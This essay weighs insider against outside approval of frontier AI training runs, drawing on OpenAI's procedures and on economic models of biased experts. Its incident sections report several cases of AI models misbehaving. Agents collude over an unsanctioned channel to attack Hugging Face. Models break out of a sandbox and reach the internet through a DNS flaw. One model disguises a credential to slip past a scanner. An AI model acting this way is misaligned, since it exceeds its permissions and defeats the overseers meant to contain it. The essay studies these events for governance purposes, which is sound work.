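# Insider expertise versus outside oversight in approving frontier AI training runs

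## Who approves a training run, and the two claims in dispute

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. At present, a company's own staff or board members decide whether it may train its next model. Researchers, campaigners and the developers disagree about whether this is wise. Some think only the developer's staff know the models and the training process well enough to judge the danger. Others think people whose money, careers and reputations depend on the next model are the wrong people to judge it.

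For several years the argument was mostly about whether a finished model was safe to release. It has since extended to earlier stages of development. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models in-house grow as the models become more capable. A model with strong hacking skills can do damage from inside the developer's own computers before its release. Approving a training run, which means deciding that it may start, continue or resume, is therefore a safety decision in its own right.

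### How a frontier model is trained

A training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially changes it. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the model a vast quantity of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make it better at predicting the next fragment of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A perplexity of ten means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely fragments.

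Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, often with access to software tools. A grader, usually another program, scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. A hazard specific to this stage is reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what the task-setter wanted. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on frontier RL runs and on its staff's use of new models. It considered these its riskiest workloads because both combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

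During a run, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Staff can test a checkpoint, return to it if later training goes wrong, or start a new run from it, so one pre-trained model can be used for many rounds of RL. Blocking a release therefore doesn't necessarily stop further training. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its planned GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to exceed the permission users had given. The company still hoped to run further RL on the same base model, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

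### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) took part in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they found an unsanctioned channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models, where they ran code on production servers, stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI had resumed the evaluations on 7 July, three days after agents crashed an internal server. It took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed it. This account follows Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring.

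### Where someone can say no

A reviewer can first refuse a training run at the start of pre-training. No model exists to test at that point, so the reviewer has only forecasts, results from smaller models and the state of the company's safeguards. Even so, Anthropic delayed pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks in 2026 and described the decision as independent of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch.

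A developer can also refuse to scale up. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run while it trained and tested at smaller scale, looking for evidence that the models behaved as intended and the safeguards worked. The larger run went ahead on 28 August, as Not For Private Gain notes. In this case, the reviewer has evidence from smaller runs and must judge whether it will carry over to the larger one.

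Resuming after a pause is a third decision. In July 2026 OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each workload to decide which could restart. On 20 September a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Training restarted on 1 October without live internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

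Stopping a run is easier than deciding to restart it. Under the monitoring rules OpenAI described in August, a highest-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI has since built a central control that can cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds. Before a restart, somebody has to judge that the repair is good enough, usually while expensive hardware sits idle.

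The last point is internal deployment, the developer's use of its own model in-house. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that staff began using under monitoring. It behaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. In one case, the model was instructed to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and published them on a public website. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on the failures, and restored limited access. Internal deployment also affects training more directly, since staff may use the current model to help with the successor run, which produces the next, more capable model.

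### Who decides now

OpenAI has published the most about its own procedure. Its main policy on severe risks is the *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025. An internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, oversees the decision. The framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels. At "High", OpenAI will not deploy a model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At "Critical", it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra, the company's newest flagship, was the first model it had placed at Critical for cybersecurity. *Not For Private Gain* points out that the framework did not by then specify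 what safeguards a Critical model requires, so the company was still working them out.

These rules take effect once a model has shown a dangerous ability, which is too late for deciding whether to begin training it. OpenAI addressed this gap on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries and defines it in terms of whether a system is safe to deploy. OpenAI applied it earlier, to training, and proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level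 of capability brings unforeseen behaviour.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure in detail. The training team writes a case covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model, and how it monitors it. Another team member then looks for holes in the case and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must answer the report. Senior leaders, including the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. The board's safety committee can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If staff discover a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

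On paper this is a considerable advance on a single leadership sign-off, but every veto that OpenAI listed belongs to a senior employee. The guidelines cover only RL, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they leave out internal and external deployment. OpenAI was also still putting them into practice when it published them. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that a model must pass a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to release. It added that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations, which does not commit the group to doing so.

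The closest thing OpenAI has to an outside check is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Foundation is the nonprofit that oversees the company. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* presented the committee as independent, under Zico Kolter. Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware give it the right to approve the company's safety and security actions. Kolter testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. Those decisions concerned releases, not training runs. OpenAI has not published the scope of "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee could refuse a training run. Not For Private Gain says that the committee's members are part-time, that it has no publicly known staff of its own,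 and that everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sits on the company's board.

Less is public about who would stop a run at the other two companies. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), a comparison of the three developers' policies, records that Anthropic escalated high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to represent the company's public mission. When a model reached an alert threshold, Google DeepMind sent its response plans for approval to corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Both arrangements kept the decision within the company's own governance. Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, a group that tracks such policies, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic then rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its core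 commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

No law yet requires an outsider's consent to a training run. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice require developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but largely leave the companies to decide what the frameworks say and to check their own compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with these rules, applies to models the company has deployed externally and only in some cases to internal ones. Training therefore falls mostly under promises that the company can amend. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails.

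### Seeing, advising and vetoing

Proposals for "outside oversight" often fail to distinguish between three powers that an outsider might have. The power to see gives the outsider access to the evidence, including test results, logs, training data and the safety case. The power to advise lets the outsider give an opinion on that evidence, and the developer must hear it but may reject it. The power to veto lets the outsider prevent the run.

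A person can hold any of these without the others. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group sees and advises, but leadership can overrule it. The board committee seems to have something close to a veto, yet part-time directors without staff may see little beyond what the company brings them. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an early version of that policy, cites the 1986 Challenger launch as a warning about advice without power, because the engineers could object but could not stop the flight. The commentary calls for four separate groups to sign off before development continues past a risky checkpoint. Mowshowitz similarly asked that OpenAI's September list include vetoes for the board and for technical staff, so that the power would not sit at one level of management. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, people from outside bodies who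 work inside a developer. Those pledges concern seeing and advising far more than vetoing.

The distinction also changes the harm an outsider's ignorance would do. An outsider whose veto is added to the company's own approval can block or delay a run that insiders want, but cannot start one they think unsafe. A badly informed veto-holder therefore causes needless delay, or approves runs and gives them credibility they have not earned. Both are real harms, but neither is the same as handing the decision to someone who does not understand it.

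### The claim for insiders

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' shared industry body, states the insider position in a report on third-party assessment. The Forum argues that internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems and development processes, and that outside assessment can complement internal safety work but cannot replace it. This is a serious argument, but the Forum speaks for companies that would lose freedom under outside control, so the argument should be judged on its merits rather than on the Forum's endorsement.

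Much of what the staff know is tacit, and little of it is written down. They remember which training tasks had broken graders, what an earlier run did when a similar setting changed, and which odd result turned out to be a bug. The Forum concedes that reviews of written safety arguments have this limitation, because documents describe the intended design, which may differ from the system actually running.

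Drawing out a model's abilities also takes skill. A score on a test for dangerous abilities depends on the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts, so a clumsy tester can get a low score from a highly capable model and make the model look safe. The Forum reports that models can be surprisingly sensitive to small changes in wording. To repeat a developer's test, an outsider may need a near-identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which are often hard to obtain.

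OpenAI's account of its long-running model is the best concrete case for insider expertise. When a security scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, the model split the credential into two disguised fragments and put them back together as it worked. Each step could pass inspection, so the problem was visible only in the whole sequence. The company's existing tests did not cover this behaviour, and staff found it by using the model and watching it. An outsider with a standard set of tests would probably have passed the same model. But the episode also supports outside oversight, since the insiders' own tests had cleared the model for use.

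Speed and secrecy also favour leaving approval to insiders. A visiting committee cannot respond to an alarm within half an hour. Detailed descriptions of safeguards can help attackers defeat them, and a full review may expose trade secrets. Few outside organisations can yet do rigorous and secure assessments. However, the argument from speed is strong for halting a run but much weaker for starting one, because developers plan large runs well in advance and OpenAI has delayed one for weeks.

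Gallagher reports a related but narrower view from Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, who thinks technologists should lead because the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that there was a reasonable case for letting the companies go first, since they understood their systems best, but argues against leaving matters there.

### The claim against them

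The opposing claim is that insiders do know more, but what they want can bias how they use that knowledge to reach a decision. Evidence about a model that does not yet exist is always ambiguous, and a person who wants a particular answer can find support for it without lying.

The most telling testimony comes from an insider, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy tied dangerous abilities to mandatory safeguards or a pause. In Gallagher's account, Karnofsky said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He was describing an incentive, and he does not believe it led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, puts the general objection more bluntly, saying that the companies should not grade their own homework.

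Money is the most obvious source of the pressure. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in 2024 that investors and suppliers of computing power, who pay for billion-dollar training runs, would not tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns. In their view, even a company founded to pursue safety comes to act like a profit-maximiser, because it needs these backers' resources to stay at the frontier. OpenAI's restructuring agreements address this danger by requiring directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. But the nonprofit whose committee provides the oversight owns a stake in the company worth nearly $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain. Two directors who recently joined the boards of both the nonprofit and the company run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers.

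A team that has spent months preparing a run has more immediate reasons than share ownership to think it sound, including career interests and attachment to the work. OpenAI's September guidelines seem designed to counter this bias. They assign the dissent report to someone other than the author of the safety case and count responsibility for safety in the performance reviews of the leaders in charge. Under both measures, the critic still works for the same company as the people being criticized.

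Competition may be the hardest of these pressures to remove from within, because a cautious company loses ground to careless competitors. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave this reason for dropping the pause commitment, telling TIME that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI similarly cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for industry-wide standards. OpenAI also proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems, but did not settle who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have. It suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity alongside other evaluations, although its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity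 figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The figures that OpenAI published to encourage a common measure come from its internal code, and according to InfoCom third parties cannot verify them.

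## Economic theory: when to leave a decision to a better-informed but interested party

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied a general form of this dispute, in which one party to a decision knows something relevant that the other does not (an information asymmetry) and also wants something different. Loan officers, for example, know the applicant better than the bank's head office does, but they often earn a reward for each loan that goes through. Economists ask who should decide in such cases, and how much the less-informed party should believe the other.

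In this section, the insider is the developer's staff and the outsider is a reviewer acting for the public. The papers are about firms, sellers and regulators, not AI, but they show how large an insider's knowledge advantage must be to outweigh a given bias. The numbers are illustrative, not measurements from any real training run.

### Advice from a biased expert

One compromise is to let the insider advise and the outsider decide. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyzes how useful such advice is when the outsider cannot check it. A sender learns a fact and sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both of them. The sender can lie, and the message affects the two parties only through the receiver's action. The receiver knows the sender's bias and allows for it.

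Crawford and Sobel looked for equilibria, situations in which neither party can gain by behaving differently. They proved that a biased sender's message reveals only the range in which the fact lies. The closer the two parties' interests are, the more the receiver gains from the best available equilibrium. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof and supplied a correct one in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*.

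A standard example illustrates the result. Suppose the right scale for a training run lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Zero means no scaling up, and 1 means the largest run the developer can afford. Only the insider knows the right value. The outsider's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen scale and the right one, so a miss of 0.2 produces four times the loss of a miss of 0.1. The insider always wants the scale higher than the right value by a fixed amount, b.

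If b is 0.1 and the outsider takes reports at face value, an insider who knows that the right scale is 0.5 will report 0.6. If the outsider expects this and subtracts 0.1, the insider will report 0.7, and so on. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of experiments with the same title as the original paper, explains that exact honesty cannot last because the insider always has a reason to act as if the right scale were slightly higher than it is.

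Honest reporting can last if the reports are less precise. The insider reports "low" if the right scale is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The outsider then chooses the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. An insider who knows that the right scale is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so an insider on either side of 0.3 gains nothing by lying. The outsider's average loss is 0.031, less than half the 0.083 that an outsider with no advice would lose on average by choosing 0.5.

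The value of advice falls quickly as the bias grows. Each range has to be wider than the one below it by 4b, which allows at most three ranges at a bias of 0.05 and only one at 0.25 or above. With a single range, every message means the same thing and the outsider learns nothing. Even at a small bias, useful advice is not guaranteed. Blume and colleagues point out that there is always another equilibrium in which the outsider ignores every message, so 0.031 is the best the outsider can hope for.

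Whether an expert tells the truth can also depend on who is listening. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons in which one sender addresses two receivers. Sometimes the sender would mislead either receiver in private but will tell both the truth in public, because a lie that helps with one would do more harm with the other. A developer that wants investors to think its model is powerful and regulators to think it is harmless might be in this position, which would be a reason to prefer public statements to separate briefings. In some versions of the game, though, a sender who would be honest with one receiver in private is no longer honest when the other is listening.

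### Handing over the decision

Wouter Dessein asked in 2002 whether the outsider would do better to leave the decision to the insider. An insider who decides alone has no reason to be vague about the facts and chooses the right scale plus b, so the outsider loses b squared every time. In the example, this loss compares with the alternatives as follows.

| Insider's bias (b) | Insider decides | Outsider decides on the insider's advice | Outsider decides with no information |
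|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.27 | 0.073 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The figures are average losses, so lower is better. Delegation has the lower loss whenever the insider's advice is informative. When the insider's reports distinguish two ranges, the loss from deciding on advice is b squared, which is the loss from delegation, plus 1/48. An outsider who decides on advice corrects the insider's bias on average but has less precise information, and in this example the imprecision causes a larger loss than the bias would under delegation.

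Outside control becomes the better choice at a bias of about 0.289, where b squared equals 0.083. This is a large bias, with the insider overshooting by more than a quarter of the whole scale. Dessein's general finding, that a receiver with a mildly biased expert should delegate rather than ask for advice, is the best theoretical support for the case for insiders. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, restate it and add that delegation is always a bad idea once advice has become worthless. The example has an exception between 0.25 and 0.289, where the insider's advice is worthless but letting the insider decide is still better than deciding without any information.

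Dessein also considered an outsider who delegates but keeps a veto, which is closer to what most reformers want. He found that keeping the veto typically leaves the outsider worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Later models are more favourable to the veto. Garfagnini and colleagues cite one by Anthony Marino, in which the threat of a veto can be worth having even when the insider's bias is small, because it discourages the insider from proposing poor projects. They also cite Tymofiy Mylovanov's finding that a veto can achieve the best possible outcome if the overseer chooses carefully what happens after a refusal. A refusal that sends the developer back to smaller runs, like OpenAI's delay of its largest RL run, therefore works differently from one that stops all work.

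Another option is to give the decision to someone whose aims lie between the insider's and the outsider's, such as a board committee. In the example, if the insider has a bias of 0.2 and a committee with a bias of 0.15 decides after hearing the insider's advice, the outsider loses about 0.038, compared with 0.040 if the insider decides. The insider gives the committee franker advice than it would give the outsider, but the gain is tiny because the committee shares most of the insider's bias.

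### When both parties make mistakes

In Dessein's comparison, the insider has perfect knowledge and the outsider knows only what the insider chooses to tell them. Neither assumption fits frontier training, because staff cannot be sure how a model that does not yet exist will behave, and an outsider with access can run tests and read logs.

Suppose instead that each party makes an estimate of the right scale and that the estimates contain random errors. The variance of an error is the average of its square, so it measures how far off the estimate tends to be. Call the insider's variance w and the outsider's v. An insider who decides loses w plus b squared, one part from error and the other from bias. An outsider who decides without bias loses v. Outside control is therefore better when

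v − w < b².

The left side is the gap in knowledge and the right side is the cost of the bias.

Suppose the variance of the insider's error, w, is 0.01 and the insider's bias, b, is 0.2. The insider's expected loss is then w + b², or 0.05. If the variance of the outsider's error, v, is 0.04, the outsider has the lower expected loss and should decide, even though the outsider's typical error is twice the insider's. If v is 0.06, the insider should decide. But if w then rises to 0.03, perhaps because the new model is unlike anything the staff have trained before, the insider's expected loss rises to 0.07 and the outsider should decide, despite knowing no more than before.

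The outcome depends on how large the knowledge gap is compared with the square of the bias, so showing only that outsiders know less, or only that staff have a conflict of interest, does not settle the question. Halving a bias of 0.2 cuts the resulting loss by three-quarters, from 0.04 to 0.01. Independent pay for safety staff could therefore achieve more than it appears to, provided it reduces the bias. Experiments with auditors and other experts give some idea of how large such biases are. The use of AI systems for research could change both v and w.

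Outsiders may also be biased. The public will blame a reviewer for a disaster but will rarely notice a useful model that the reviewer delayed, so reviewers have reason to lean towards refusal. If the outsider's bias is c, the outsider's loss becomes v + c². In the case above, where v is 0.04, a bias of only 0.1 towards caution raises the outsider's loss to 0.05 and eliminates the advantage.

An outsider can still listen to the insider, however, and may know things the insider does not. Garfagnini and colleagues mention a model by Milton Harris and Artur Raviv in which each side has information about a different part of the problem. A government reviewer might know how well hospitals and power companies can resist an AI-assisted cyberattack, or what happened when a rival trained a similar model. An outsider who combines such knowledge with the insider's advice can do better than v alone would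 lead us to expect.

### Approving or refusing a run

Approval is often a yes-or-no decision, which makes the effect of bias easier to see. Suppose a run brings a benefit of 1 if all goes well and a harm of 99 if it does not. At a 1% chance of harm, the expected benefit and the expected harm are both 0.99, so the run is worth approving only if the chance of harm is below 1%.

Now suppose the insider receives the whole benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm, because the rest falls on people outside the company. The insider's harm is then 9.9, and the run looks worthwhile to the insider up to a risk of about 9%. At a risk of 5%, the insider expects a gain of about 0.46, while society expects a loss of 4. The insider and someone deciding for society may therefore agree about the evidence and still reach opposite decisions. If the insider also received only a tenth of the benefit, the limit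 would return to 1%, so the distortion comes from the difference between the insider's shares of benefit and harm. A reviewer who bears all the blame for harm but gets a tenth of the credit for benefits makes the opposite mistake and refuses any run with a risk above about 0.1%.

Garfagnini and colleagues built their model for decisions of this kind. A project is either good or bad. The insider sees imperfect evidence about which it is, and gets an extra benefit if a good project goes ahead. The outsider at first knows only how often such projects turn out well. The insider recommends approval whenever the evidence meets the insider's own standard, which is lower than the outsider's. If this bias is small, the outsider accepts every recommendation, and the result is the same as if the insider had decided. If the bias is large and the outsider would refuse without advice, the outsider refuses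 everything. Unlike in the example about scale, asking for advice does no worse than delegation, and it does better when the advice is worthless.

An outsider who has no evidence to tell safe runs from dangerous ones should either approve them all or refuse them all. Suppose 90% of the runs that insiders want to approve carry a 0.1% chance of harm and 10% carry a 5% chance. The average risk is 0.59%, below the 1% limit, so the outsider should approve them all, including the dangerous ones. If the dangerous runs make up 30%, the average is 1.57% and the outsider should refuse them all, including the safe ones. The outsider formally has the final say in both cases, but that power is useful only with evidence that separates the two kinds of run.

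Garfagnini and colleagues next consider an outsider whose evidence is as good as the insider's. Of the arrangements they compare, the outsider does best by hearing the insider's advice but keeping the decision. The outsider refuses if its own evidence is very bad, approves if it is very good, and otherwise follows the insider's recommendation. If the insider can say only yes or no, this is no better than delegating the cases in between. It is better if the insider can say more, such as how strong the evidence is.

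An overseer who keeps the decision and hears the insider's advice also does better than under a rule that both must vote to approve. This is surprising because the joint rule resembles the common proposal to add an outside veto to the company's own approval. The joint rule makes the insider less careful, since an insider who knows that someone else must also agree can vote yes on weaker evidence than one who decides alone. Outside reviewers could reduce this danger by examining the developer's reasoning and recording cases where the developer supported a run that the reviewers then had to stop.

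### Holding a veto and being able to use it

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A superior can always overrule a subordinate but will usually refrain if the subordinate is much better informed and their aims are not too far apart. The superior then approves the subordinate's proposals with little scrutiny, so the subordinate has real authority and the superior's legal right to decide may matter little.

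Aghion and Tirole's "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997) models a principal and an agent who each spend effort finding out which projects are good. If the principal succeeds, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent succeeds, she accepts his. The equations imply that, for given levels of effort, the right to overrule is worth the chance that both are informed, multiplied by what the principal loses when the agent gets his way. Suppose the principal is an outside overseer with a 20% chance of understanding a training run, the agent is an insider with an 80% chance, and the insider's favourite plan costs the outsider 40% of the value at stake. The right to overrule is then worth 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 6% of the value. If the outsider's chance of understanding the run rose to 80%, the right would be worth about 26%.

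Several of the conditions that Aghion and Tirole say transfer real control to subordinates exist at the frontier companies. Overloaded superiors have little time to investigate each proposal, and even less when a decision is urgent. Superiors are also weaker when several of them must agree before intervening. OpenAI's part-time board committee is at obvious risk of rubber-stamping proposals, whatever its formal powers. Aghion and Tirole also note that company directors and outside members of thesis juries usually have to accept a finished document if they first get involved when it arrives. A reviewer who first sees a safety case just before a training run will be in much the same position.

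Their strongest argument for insiders is that an agent who expects the principal to overrule him has less reason to find things out, so close supervision can leave everyone less informed. It isn't clear how far this applies to a developer, which needs to understand its models for commercial reasons anyway. They also limit the argument to cases where nobody knows in advance which choice is wrong. Where the wrong action is known beforehand, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, more checking improves behaviour. Checking that training systems have no live internet access falls into this second category, while judging whether an untried training method will produce a deceptive model is closer to the first, where supervision can discourage effort.

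Who holds authority can also affect how much the insider discloses. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate shares information that helps the superior investigate only if he expects to do better under an informed superior than under an uninformed one. If the outsider's choice would give the insider 30% of the benefit of his favourite plan, and he has an 80% chance of getting that plan through while the outsider stays uninformed, he will keep quiet. An insider with the final say has no such reason to hide information, because the outsider cannot use it to overrule him. Outside control could therefore cut off the information it depends on, and a legal duty to disclose is the natural remedy.

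Aghion and Tirole describe a middle course, which they call contingent delegation, in which the agent may start a project without permission and the principal may stop it later at some cost. Because of that cost, she stops it only when she discovers a serious problem. A rule that let developers start training runs freely and gave outsiders the power to halt them would work the same way. Outsiders would not have to review every routine run, but they would tolerate many moderate risks to avoid the cost of a halt.

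### Evidence that the outsider can check

The models of advice assume that the outsider cannot check the insider's claims. The theory changes a good deal if the outsider can check the evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most work on direct communication into these two branches. The first follows Sobel and Crawford, and the second follows 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie.

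Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls his version a persuasion game and gives two examples, a salesman facing a buyer and a regulated firm facing a regulator. The salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He may hide any of them or describe them vaguely, but he may not misreport them. Milgrom proved that a buyer who reads silence as bad news learns everything relevant, and he credits Grossman with essentially the same argument.

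Suppose a safety test gives a run a risk score from 1, the safest, to 5, and the reviewer knows that the developer has the result. If all scores are equally likely and every developer keeps quiet, the reviewer will assume an average score of 3. A developer with a 1 or a 2 can do better by showing the result. The developers still silent then have a 3, 4 or 5, an average of 4, so a developer with a 3 will show its result too. That leaves scores of 4 and 5, an average of 4.5, so a developer with a 4 also discloses. Only a developer with a 5 has no reason to disclose, so the reviewer can infer that score from silence.

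This gives an outside reviewer a way around the knowledge gap, because self-interest leads the insider to disclose the evidence. Aghion and Tirole note a similar possibility in a footnote. If some projects would do real harm and the agent can prove that his is not among them, an uninformed principal can withhold approval until he does. This works only if the principal can refuse. A reviewer who must approve the run anyway, or who fears the consequences of delay, cannot make the insider worse off for staying silent.

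Milgrom's result requires that the buyer can verify both the product data and the seller's claim "I have reported everything I know". A reviewer who sees only the tests that a developer chooses to send cannot verify that claim. Access to the full record of evaluations, including abandoned and failed ones, would come much closer to meeting the requirement. A missing result is also ambiguous if the developer may never have run the test, and a developer might avoid running tests whose results it would have to show. Milgrom suggests a way to model a seller when the buyer cannot verify what data the seller has, but does not pursue it.

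Limited attention causes a separate problem. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows the most favourable data. In that equilibrium, a reviewer with time to read five results out of forty would see the best five, and could infer only that the other thirty-five were no better than the worst of those. Choosing which five to read would help this reviewer, but receiving more documents would not.

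The staff's tacit knowledge is closer to the unverifiable message in Crawford and Sobel's model. Outsiders can obtain logs, test results and training data on demand, but they will get hunches only from staff who want to share them.

### Inspectors who side with the inspected

An expert inspector may supply the knowledge an overseer lacks, but also has interests of their own. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models this problem with a principal who employs a supervisor to watch an agent. The supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence about the agent, which he can report or conceal but cannot invent. If the evidence would cost the agent money, the agent has reason to pay the supervisor to conceal it.

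Suppose an inspector's report would cost a developer 100 in delay and earn the inspector 5. Any secret payment between 5 and 100 then leaves both better off. Tirole proposes rewarding the inspector at least as well for honest reporting as for silence, or reducing what the inspected party gains from concealment. A delayed frontier run can cost so much that no public body could match the developer's potential offer. It may be more practical to make side deals hard to arrange and sustain, for instance by banning later employment with the developer, rotating inspectors, and using a second inspector who might find the same evidence.

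The payment need not be a bribe. An inspector who hopes for a job, a research grant or continued access has something to lose by reporting. So does a safety team that depends on the goodwill of the team whose run it is reviewing. An inspector who spends months at a developer will learn more, which lowers v, but will also have more chances to collude with the staff.

### Unknown motives and irreversible harm

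Unlike the receiver in Sobel and Crawford's model, a reviewer of training runs does not know the size of the insider's bias, which weakens the case for delegation. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. The average is 0.2, but the outsider's expected loss from delegation is 0.08, twice the loss from a known bias of 0.2 and almost as much as the 0.083 lost by guessing. Garfagnini and colleagues cite a paper by Ottaviani in which uncertainty about the expert's bias makes advice better than delegation. Staff who prepare a run of unprecedented scale also see only part of what matters, and Garfagnini and colleagues report that with such experts either advice or delegation can be better, even if the bias is small.

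Repeated dealings could help an outsider discover a developer's bias, since a developer that misjudges or misleads will lose credibility at the next review. But the outsider can learn from experience only if the mistakes are survivable. Aghion and Tirole note that a superior who deals with the same people many times can build a reputation for leaving small matters alone and stepping in on important ones.

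The most serious gap between the models and a dangerous training run is in how the models weigh harm. The squared loss in the example treats a run that is too cautious as being as bad as one that is equally reckless, and an average makes sense when good outcomes can offset bad ones. A company that refuses a safe run can start it next month, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. Small risks also add up. If insiders approve ten runs with independent 9% chances of serious harm, the chance that at least one does harm is about 61%. With a limit of 1% per run, that chance is at most about 10%.

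## Experiments on how self-interest affects expert judgment

The economic models take the size of the insider's bias as given. Researchers usually measure such biases by giving people the same evidence but different interests, then comparing their judgments.

### Bias that comes with a role

In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed their own and their coauthors' experiments on why people in legal disputes fail to settle. The experimenters randomly assigned volunteers to be plaintiffs or defendants and had both sides read the same case file. Each side tended to think a fair outcome was one that favoured it. Babcock and Loewenstein traced this bias to selective evaluation of the evidence and found that it causes negotiations to fail and that correcting it makes failure less common. They reported a similar bias among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.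 Most later research also finds that people in disputes are too optimistic, but some experiments have found pessimism.

Professional auditors are closer to the people who review training runs. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules offered no clear answer. They told half the auditors that the company had hired them and the other half that an outside investor had. Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. Experience made no difference. The effect is modest, and the auditors' own valuations did not differ significantly between the two groups. The effect may have been small because the employer was hypothetical and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence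 and bias".

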